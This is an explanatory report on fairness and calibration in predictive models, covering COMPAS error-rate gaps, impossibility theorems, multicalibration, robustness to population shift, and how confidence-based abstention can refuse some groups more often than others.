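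If COMPAS had rated white defendants in Broward County with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their lower base rate of reoffending would still have given them a false positive rate of 27.5%, against 44.8% for Black defendants. Chouldechova found that error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off she tried, including the stricter one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

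She also calculates the effect on defendants. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by that fixed penalty times the gap in FPR. If the penalty is an extra 30 days in jail, for example, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 6.4 days more on average than white defendants who would not. The gap would have different consequences if a high score led to help instead of punishment, as it is meant to with some risk tools.

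### What it takes to equalise error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which only compares people with the favourable outcome. For a lender, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria, but it fails demographic parity, the older requirement to select the same share of each group, whenever the base rates differ.

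Their method leaves the trained model alone and changes only the decisions. It picks a separate threshold for each group and, where that isn't enough, tosses a coin for some people. Take the disease test from the start of this report, which gave everyone a score of 0.7 or 0.2. The clinic's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 20% in group 1, but 33% and 25% in group 2. To equalise them, the clinic can leave group 2 alone and change its decisions in group 1 at random:

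- It stops flagging one in nine of the people who scored 0.7.
- It starts flagging seven in 36 of the people who scored 0.2.

Both groups then have the same two error rates, 33% and 25%. Nobody in group 2 is better off, and group 1 gets worse decisions. No other rule that uses only these scores and group membership could equalise the rates and lower both, because the scores for group 2 don't contain enough information. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because whoever runs the system can reduce errors only by improving predictions for the group it serves worst.

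"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also describes a limit of its criterion, equalized odds, using two cases that look identical in terms of score, group and outcome. In one, the best score takes a person's group into account, directly or through a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score depends only on wealth, which happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object to the first score and not the second, but no criterion that compares only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two cases, including equalized odds and calibration within groups.

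### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. In addition to calibration within groups, they consider two conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

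Under their theorem, a score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where everyone gets a score of 0 or 1 and every score is right. The other is equal base rates across groups, where giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions but is of little use. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

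The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people without the property, and let b be the average amount by which people with the property fall short of a score of 1. Then

(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b) = p

which simplifies to

a = b × p / (1 − p)

The balance conditions require a and b to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only when a and b are 0, which means prediction is perfect.

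The conflict remains even if calibration is weakened to sufficiency, which requires people with the same score to have the same risk in both groups but doesn't require the score to equal that risk. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when base rates differ, only a score that reveals every outcome with certainty can satisfy sufficiency and also have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. They trace such conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

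### Equalising one cost and keeping calibration

Since a calibrated score can't usually match both a and b across groups, Pleiss and colleagues ask whether it can match one of them. They treat a and b as the score's false-positive and false-negative rates. On a graph of b against a, a group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate, p. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. The far end of each line is the score that gives everyone in the group the base rate, so that a = p and b = 1 − p.

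For example, suppose a disease test gives calibrated scores to two groups of 100 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 30 people, all ill | 4 people, all ill |
| Score 0.5 | 40 people, 20 ill | 32 people, 16 ill |
| Score 0 | 30 people, none ill | 64 people, none ill |
| Base rate, p | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average shortfall of the ill, b | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score of the healthy, a | 0.2 | 0.1 |

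Pleiss and colleagues let the user choose a cost, which can be a, b or a weighted sum of the two. Their method then makes the groups' costs equal:

1. Start with the best calibrated score available for each group, and calculate the cost in each.
2. In the group with the lower cost, pick a share α of the people at random.
3. Replace their scores with the group's base rate, and leave everyone else's alone.

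The share is

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (base-rate cost − lower cost)

where the base-rate cost is what the lower-cost group would have if everyone in it got the base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random selection from a group has the same base rate as the group.

Suppose the user wants ill people to get equally accurate scores in both groups, so b must be equal. It is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 would raise its b to 0.5, so to reach 0.4, the share of group 1 that must get this score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), or two thirds. The number of people in group 1 who get a definite and correct answer then falls from 60 to about 20. Nobody's score becomes more accurate, and the gap in a grows from 0.1 to 0.3, because a rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in group 1 and stays at 0.1 in group 2.

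Equalising a instead would do even more damage. The value of a in group 2 would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the value it takes when every score in the group is replaced by the base rate. Doctors could then not use the test to distinguish between patients in group 2. If a in group 1 were higher than 0.2, no calibrated score for group 2 could match it.

Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalises costs only by making one group's predictions worse, and it chooses at random who loses information. A fairer way to choose might answer the second objection. The worse predictions are unavoidable if nobody can improve on the original scores, because the paper proves that no calibrated solution then has lower error rates. It also proves that equalising two different costs at once again requires perfect prediction.

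They tried the method on three datasets:

| Prediction | Groups | Cost equalised | Result with calibration kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | b | Possible, but the gap in a grew |
| Heart disease | Middle-aged people and seniors | Both errors, with misses counting three times as much | Possible with little change |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | a | Impossible |

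The scores for the heart data needed little change because the two groups' combined error rates were already almost equal, though the groups still had different mixtures of false alarms and misses. With COMPAS, matching the two groups would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving all of them the base rate. Pleiss and colleagues also applied Hardt and colleagues' method to all three datasets. It roughly matched both error rates, but the scores were no longer calibrated.

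They conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both. For COMPAS, they suggest collecting more data or finding better features to improve predictions for Black defendants, which would reduce the disparity without making anyone else's scores worse.

### Does the paper show that calibration improves fairness?

Karandikar and colleagues cite this paper for their claim about fairness. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, describes it more loosely as drawing "a link" between calibration and the evaluation of fairness. The link exists, but most of the paper is about the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

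Pleiss and colleagues regard calibration within groups as important, for the reasons in the previous section. They assume it and ask which error rates a model can still equalise. None of their experiments tests whether improving a poorly calibrated model's calibration makes it fairer by some other measure. The paper therefore supports the claim that better calibration improves fairness only if "fairness" means calibration within groups, which makes the claim true by definition. If "fairness" means equalized odds, the paper is evidence against the claim.

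### How much do small violations help?

The theorems concern exact equality, which nobody expects from real data. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that the theorems' practical importance is overstated, and that meeting several criteria at once without losing accuracy is "much more attainable than previously believed". *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that tests on 18 real datasets found many models that approximately met fairness criteria that conflict in theory.

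Chouldechova's equation shows when a calibrated score can plausibly come close to equal error rates. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both groups, base rates of 0.50 and 0.45 give false positive rates (FPRs) of 17.5% and 14.3%, a gap that many people would accept. Base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 give a gap of 13 points. A much more accurate test, with a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, would reduce the FPRs for those last two base rates to 5.0% and 1.3%. This agrees with an approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, in which nearly meeting all three fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

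COMPAS has neither, so the compromise would have to be larger. With the base rates in ProPublica's data and an FNR of 30% for both groups, a PPV of 65% for Black defendants and 55% for white defendants would give FPRs of 39.9% and 37.2%. A ten-point gap in PPV would almost close the gap in error rates. The equation doesn't show whether anyone could build such a tool, or whether Northpointe's defenders would call it fair.

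Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness there is to divide up. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated for both groups pooled together and predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (share of group 1 among positives − share of group 1 among negatives)

Imbalance combines the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration combines the differences between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. Both measures give more weight to an outcome or score when it is common and the groups are well represented among the people who have it.

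In the example with 100 people in each group, the mean squared error is 0.09. Group 1 has 50 of the 70 ill people and 50 of the 130 healthy ones, so the total unfairness is 0.09 × (0.714 − 0.385), or 0.030. All of it is imbalance, because the scores are calibrated within both groups. Withholding two thirds of group 1's scores removes the imbalance among the ill, but it raises the mean squared error to 0.14 and the total unfairness to 0.046, so it adds more unfairness of another kind than it removes.

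Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern on COMPAS and other data, where most of the existing fairness methods they tested exchanged one violation for another. Methods that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total violation. More accurate predictions reduce it, which agrees with Pleiss and colleagues' advice about COMPAS. However, violations in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be small even when individual violations are large.

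### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

The conflict also depends on what has to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions compare average scores, while equalized odds in its original form compares decisions. Decisions can have equal error rates even when the score behind them is calibrated within groups and the base rates differ:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50 of 100 ill | 20 of 100 ill |
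| Higher score | 0.80 for 50 people, 40 ill | 0.50 for 32 people, 16 ill |
| Lower score | 0.20 for 50 people, 10 ill | 0.06 for 68 people, 4 ill |

If the clinic flags everyone who scores above 0.4, its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20% in each group. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because ill people have a higher average score in group 1 (0.68) than in group 2 (0.41), and the PPV is 80% in group 1 but 50% in group 2. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at the same threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be higher in one group.

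*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out when such scores exist. Using them seems a more attractive compromise than withholding scores at random, since a doctor can still see that a flagged patient in group 1 is more likely to be ill than one in group 2. But it doesn't meet Northpointe's criterion, because a flag alone implies a different probability of illness in each group.

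Someone who prioritises equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups can use the method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) to turn calibrated scores into decisions. If the scores are slightly off, the gap in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error, so scores that are off by up to three points can cause a gap of at most six. Brahmbhatt and colleagues' definition of fairness avoids the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because calibration within groups is enough to satisfy it.

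Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above one half. It predicts 0.75 for people above and 0.25 for people below. One group makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, but within each half, outcomes don't depend on group. The average outcome is then 0.7 in that group and 0.3 in the other. The predictions are far from perfect, but each is equally accurate for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

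## Does calibration for many groups also protect against a change in population?

A score that is calibrated within each group stays calibrated when the mix of groups changes. Calibration within groups therefore protects against one kind of distribution shift, which is useful whatever one's view of fairness.

In the earlier example of 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.9, the network was calibrated overall because it was right about 92.5% of group A and 80% of group B, who made up 20% of the patients. Now suppose the hospital takes over a clinic in another district, and group B grows to 60% of its patients. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.9 becomes

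0.4 × 92.5% + 0.6 × 80% = 85%

The network is now overconfident by five points, although the network and both groups are the same as before. If it had assigned a confidence of 0.925 to group A and 0.80 to group B, its average confidence would have fallen to 0.85 along with its accuracy.

The general proof takes one line. Among people with score r in the new population, let w_a be the share who belong to group a. If the score is calibrated within groups and the groups themselves stay the same, then

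P(Y = 1 | s = r) = Σ_a w_a × P(Y = 1 | s = r, A = a) = Σ_a w_a × r = r

because the shares add up to 1. Brahmbhatt and colleagues rely on the same step for overall calibration, and it works for any shares. It also covers approximate calibration. If the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most 0.05 in each group, it is at most 0.05 in every mix of them, since errors in different groups can offset each other but can't exceed their weighted average.

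Calibration for each group can still fail to protect against a change in population if the makeup of a group changes. Suppose half of group B is under 60 and half is older, and diagnoses are right for 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones. A confidence of 0.80 is calibrated for group B as a whole. But if three quarters of group B at the new clinic are older, accuracy there is only 75%. Treating the two age bands as separate groups would solve this problem, but accuracy might still differ between men and women within each band.

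### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed calibrating a score on a large collection of groups at once, where the groups may overlap. A score is α-multicalibrated if, in every group in the collection, the true average risk among people with score v is within α of v. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group.

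The philosopher Hu pointed out that a score can't be calibrated on every possible group unless it is perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a simple computation could identify from the available data, such as all combinations of up to four attributes. This still demands much more than calibration by race or sex. The lender who judged applicants only by neighbourhood had a score that was calibrated within groups A and B, but people in the south with a steady income defaulted 10% of the time and got a score of 0.28. The score is therefore not multicalibrated if the groups include people with a steady income. This check only works if the lender records income, and multicalibration doesn't correct biased labels.

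### Finding and fixing the gaps

The algorithm can start from an existing model or give everyone a score of 0.5. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals.
2. Search every group and every interval for a set of people whose average score differs from their actual rate of the outcome by more than a tolerance. Skip sets that are too small.
3. Add the difference to the score of everyone in that set.
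4. Repeat until no such set remains.

For example, take 100 people in each of four categories, with disease rates of 20% for younger women, 40% for older women, 40% for younger men and 80% for older men. The collection contains four overlapping groups: women, men, younger people and older people. Everyone starts with a predicted risk of 0.5.

| Set with a gap | People | Old score | New score | Fall in squared error |
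|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women at 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0200 |
| Men at 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0050 |
| Younger people at 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Older people at 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| Younger people at 0.6 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0100 |
| Older people at 0.6 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0100 |

The last column shows how much the average squared distance between people's scores and their true risks fell. The scores ended up exactly right for all four categories, but this was partly luck. If the rates had been 20%, 80%, 80% and 20%, each of the four groups would have averaged 50%, and the algorithm would have left everyone at 0.5. To find those differences, it would need "younger women" and the other combinations as groups of their own.

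The squared error also explains why the algorithm stops. Correcting a gap of δ in a set that makes up a share w of the population lowers the error by w × δ². The algorithm ignores very small gaps and very small sets, so every correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the corrections must end. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, unlike most ways of equalising error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it need not raise an existing model's squared error by more than 6α.

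The amount of labelled data it needs grows roughly in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8.

One problem is that the algorithm checks scores on the same data that earlier corrections used, which can make it fit accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the answers the algorithm gets from the data, a technique from privacy research. Running time is another problem, because the basic algorithm has to check every group. For very large collections of groups, a second learning algorithm can search for gaps instead, but in the worst case this search is also hard.

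To score a new person, the system needs a record of the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving them as a list and applying them one at a time.

### From groups to unknown populations

Changing the mix of groups amounts to giving people different weights. When group B grew from 20% to 60% of the patients, each of its members counted three times as much as before, and each member of group A half as much. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea from group weights to weights that can depend on any of a person's features.

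Let w(x) be how many times as common people with features x are in the new population as in the original one. If the link between features and outcomes hasn't changed (covariate shift), then

average of (Y − s) in the new population = average of w(x) × (Y − s) in the original one

The right-hand side uses only the original data. If it is within α of zero for every w in a large collection, the average score is within α of the average outcome in any new population that one of those weights describes, even if nobody knows in advance which population it will be. Unlike this method, online recalibration, which Hu and colleagues study, needs labels from the new population.

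The usual alternative is propensity scoring, which estimates w separately for each new population and reweights the original data to match it. Kim and colleagues prove that their method's error is at most the sum of propensity scoring's error, α, and a term for how far the weights in the collection are from the true ones.

They tested this on two US health surveys of about 20,000 adults each, by estimating how many people died within 15 years. The first survey had twice the share of people aged 75 and over, and its death rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% in the second. Using outcomes only from the first survey, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and then corrected it with a version of the algorithm above. The errors for the second survey, in percentage points, include:

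| | True death rate | First survey's rate | Propensity scoring | Ordinary forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | +8.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Black people | 18.9% | +4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic people | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

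The corrected forest's estimates were closer to the actual death rate than the ordinary forest's in 11 of the 12 demographic groups reported, and closer than those from this form of propensity scoring in nine. But it still estimated the death rate of the youngest adults at 4.0%, when the actual rate was 2.2%.

In a second test, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of weights. Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from online interviews while making the two populations more and more different. When the shift followed a logistic formula, a predictor corrected with linear regression stayed accurate, but one corrected with decision trees made considerable errors. The predictor corrected with decision trees did well only when the shift also had a tree structure.

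These results concern averages over a population. An average can be right while scores are too high for some people and too low for others, because this version of the method doesn't check each score level separately. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that the full property can also carry over to a shifted population if the collection contains suitable weights. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to prediction and measures of uncertainty, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to treatment effects.

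### Calibration across several training domains

The link between features and outcomes can also vary from place to place, and a network may rely on a feature for which it does. Suppose a network reads scans from two hospitals. Of the patients scanned on a portable scanner, 90% are ill at the first hospital and 60% at the second. If each hospital supplies the same number of these patients, giving them all a score of 0.75 is calibrated on the pooled data but wrong by 15 percentage points at each hospital. At a third hospital, where only 30% of such patients are ill, the score would be wrong by 45 points. Now suppose a certain kind of lesion means an 80% chance of illness at both of the first two hospitals. A network that relies on the lesion instead can be calibrated at both, and is more likely to be calibrated at the third.

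*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes training or adjusting a model so that it is calibrated in each training domain separately. The paper proves that under certain conditions such a model doesn't rely on misleading clues like the scanner, and it reports better performance on unseen domains.

If 90% of portable-scanner patients were ill at both training hospitals, calibration at both would not expose the problem. A network that could identify the hospital from the image could also be calibrated at both, by predicting a 0.9 probability of illness for these patients at one hospital and 0.6 at the other.

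*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) connects this idea to multicalibration by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the features. In the pooled data, 75% of the portable-scanner patients are ill. To imitate the third hospital, each ill patient gets a weight of 0.4 and each healthy one 2.8. This lowers the share who are ill to 30%, so a score of 0.75 fails the check.

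Suppose the collection includes such weights for every population the model might meet, and the squared calibration error is at most α under all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that no adjustment of the scores could then lower the model's squared error by more than 2√α in any of those populations. They also prove that, in this setting, multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which means that the same scores are best in every domain. But weights that depend on the outcome can make the requirement too strict. The true probabilities always satisfy it when the weights depend only on features, whereas only a perfect predictor can satisfy it for some weights that depend on the outcome. A model may also have to ignore clues that work well on the original data, which lowers its accuracy there.

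Their algorithm corrects a model using weights estimated from labelled training domains. In a test of predicting incomes with occupations as the domains, it reduced the error on new domains from 0.487 to 0.428, compared with 0.455 for Wald and colleagues' method. Training on data from the new domains gave an error of 0.332. In a test of estimating poverty from satellite images of other countries, the correlation with the true values rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, well within the margin of error. Both tests measure how accurate the predictions are, so they don't directly show whether the model stayed calibrated when the population changed.

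### Does multicalibration help in practice?

Ordinary training may already achieve much of this. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables of personal data, images and text. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and recorded the calibration error in the worst one, using a smoothed version of ECE. Some of their results:

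| Data | Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey | Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| Online comments | DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews | ResNet, 56 layers | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier that is often badly calibrated, and DistilBERT is a small language model. Isotonic regression uses no information about groups, but it performed almost as well as the two multicalibration algorithms in many tests and better than both on the online comments.

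On the tables of personal data, multicalibration did not significantly improve small neural networks in most cases. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups. Multicalibration helped more with images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision transformer used to detect cancer in tissue slides.

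Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and needed held-out data that could have been used for training. On one set of mortgage applications, the setting that was best for the worst group lowered accuracy by about two points. They recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. All their tasks had two classes, and the amount of data needed for multicalibration usually grows exponentially with the number of classes.

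The study was about fairness, but the worst group's calibration error also limits how much a change in population can raise the overall error. The neural network in the first row had an overall calibration error of 0.024. If only the mix of age bands changed, that error could rise to at most 0.086, the worst group's error. Reducing the worst group's error lowers this limit, whether by multicalibration or isotonic regression.

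More recent work mostly tries to make the methods easier to use. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to re-sorting scores into intervals at every correction. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies whether incomplete or indirect labels can replace clean held-out labels.

Hansen and colleagues note that Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to improve language models' overall confidence scores, but did not focus on fairness to protected groups. The problem that Kim and colleagues address also arises when language models are used in place of human raters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) corrects for the bias that arises when human ratings come from an unrepresentative sample of people and texts. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model's predictions with reweighting and needs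 only one of the two to be accurate.

### Inputs that no weight can reach

All the guarantees for new populations depend on reweighting examples already in the data. The animal network discussed earlier had a confidence of 0.67 at night but was right only 51% of the time. If 5% of its labelled photographs were taken at night, and "night" is one of the groups, the algorithm can lower its confidence on them to 0.51. The network then stays calibrated in winter, when half the photographs may be taken at night. If all the labelled photographs were taken in the daytime, the algorithm has no data to correct the network's confidence at night.

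The same applies to bicycles. The training data contains none, so reweighting it cannot account for them. A network that is multicalibrated on animals could therefore still give every bicycle a confidence of 0.95, as in the earlier example. Adding labelled bicycles as a separate group would help with bicycles if the network could express a confidence near zero, but it would not guarantee calibrated confidence on scooters.

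## Who is refused when a model abstains on low confidence?

Detection affects fairness when a confidence threshold determines which people get an automatic answer. In selective classification, a model answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of people who get an answer.

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 people in each of two groups. Its confidence is always 0.95 or 0.60, and it is calibrated at both levels in both groups. In group A, 80% of people get the higher confidence, but in group B only 50% do. The clinic uses diagnoses with a confidence above 0.8 and refuses the rest:

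| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95, answered | 800 people, 760 right | 500 people, 475 right |
| Confidence 0.60, refused | 200 people, 120 right | 500 people, 300 right |
| Accuracy among those answered | 95% | 95% |
| Share refused | 20% | 50% |
| Right diagnoses withheld | 120 of 880 (14%) | 300 of 775 (39%) |
| Wrong diagnoses withheld | 80 of 120 (67%) | 200 of 225 (89%) |

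An audit of the answered cases would find no difference between the groups, although the clinic refuses people in group B two and a half times as often. To refuse only 20% of group B, the clinic would have to use 300 of the diagnoses with 0.60 confidence, which would lower accuracy among group B's answered cases to 82%.

Now suppose the network is overconfident about group B, and only 85% of its diagnoses made with 0.95 confidence are right. Then 15% of the answers in group B are wrong, three times the rate in group A. Lowering the confidence of these diagnoses to 0.85 would restore calibration, but they would still pass the threshold of 0.8. If the clinic then raised the threshold to 0.9, it would refuse everyone in group B. Recalibration can therefore replace unequal errors with unequal refusals, but it can't make the diagnoses for group B more accurate.

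### Why abstaining can widen the gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading clue:

| Data | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
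| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Each group is defined by the true answer and whether the clue is present. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men, who make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. In the X-rays, it is patients with fluid around the lung but no device. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network that relies on the tube will miss the patients who may still need treatment.

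Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but the average does not show differences between groups. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. The margin of an answer is its confidence, on a scale where 0 means completely unsure, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ and a wrong one when it is at most −τ. In between, it abstains. If the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 has these effects:

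| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstentions | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstaining removes answers from the middle of each curve. In the third group, the remaining answers include more confident mistakes than confident successes, so accuracy falls. Accuracy rises in the first two groups, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this general kind, a higher threshold raises accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%, as it did for blond men in CelebA.

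They also compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same total number of right and wrong answers but chooses at random which of each to withhold. Random withholding satisfies equalized odds for the decision to answer. On all five datasets, abstaining by confidence helped the worst group less than random withholding did.

In the clinic example, where both groups are calibrated, the comparison gives a different result. The random method would answer 68% of group A and 62% of group B, with accuracies of 97% and 93%. When the clinic uses confidence instead, group B gets more accurate answers (95%) but fewer of them (50%). Jones and colleagues compare only accuracy and leave the drawbacks of abstaining and unequal coverage to future work.

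Training networks with group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, shrank the gaps. Abstaining then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. Group DRO requires a record of each training example's group.

### What calibration within groups adds

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* that abstaining never lowers a group's accuracy if the score is calibrated within that group. With calibration, accuracy among the people who get an answer equals their average confidence. Raising the threshold removes the lowest confidences, so the average can't fall, and it is never below the threshold. The same holds for precision (positive predictive value).

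The guarantee is useful, but accuracy gaps between groups can still grow. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.99 for half of group A, 0.60 for the other half, and 0.81 for everyone in group B. If the model is calibrated for both groups, its overall accuracy is 79.5% for A and 81% for B. A threshold of 0.8 refuses the less confident half of A and no one in B, which raises accuracy for A to 99% and leaves B at 81%. Bu and colleagues expect precision gaps to shrink in most applications, because the best group's precision soon nears 100% and the other group can catch up.

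The guarantee also does not cover groups defined partly by the true answer, like those of Jones and colleagues. Suppose 2% of men are blond and a network labels every man "not blond" with a confidence of 0.98. The network is perfectly calibrated for men, but it is wrong about every blond man and would not abstain on any of them at a threshold below 0.98.

Bu and colleagues add a penalty during training to bring networks closer to sufficiency, the weaker form of calibration within groups. They train a separate classifier for each group on the features the network has learned. The penalty measures how much better the classifier for a person's own group predicts their outcome than the classifier for a randomly chosen group does. If the choice of classifier makes no difference, group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide, as sufficiency requires.

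They compared this with ordinary training and group DRO. The table shows the gap in precision between two groups, averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Data | Groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | Sex | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | Gender | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | Mention of Christianity | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
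| CheXpert-device | Support device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The largest improvement was on Adult, but the researchers had created much of the problem there by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. The penalty also reduced accuracy on Adult, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.931 to 0.887. Accuracy rose on the other three datasets.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the approach to models that predict a quantity, and proves that under sufficiency each group's squared error falls as the model abstains more often. Neither paper's theorem limits how much more often a model may refuse one group than another.

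### Why rare groups look unusual to a detector

Many OOD and anomaly detectors flag inputs that are rare in the training data. Suppose a detector uses one measured feature, and its values in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width with centres far apart. If group B makes up 10% of the training data, the data are nine times as sparse around a typical member of group B as around a typical member of group A. A threshold that flags 5% of the training data would flag 2% of group A and 32% of group B. If group B made up only 1% of the data, the same 5% threshold would flag everyone in it.

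The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes this correlation between minority groups and outliers as a particular difficulty for fairness. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) similarly notes that the behaviour considered mainstream tends to reflect the majority. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* goes further and says that fairness and anomaly detection "seem to have fundamental contrast with each other". Fairness requires treating minorities and majorities equally, while an anomaly detector gives higher scores to whatever is rare.

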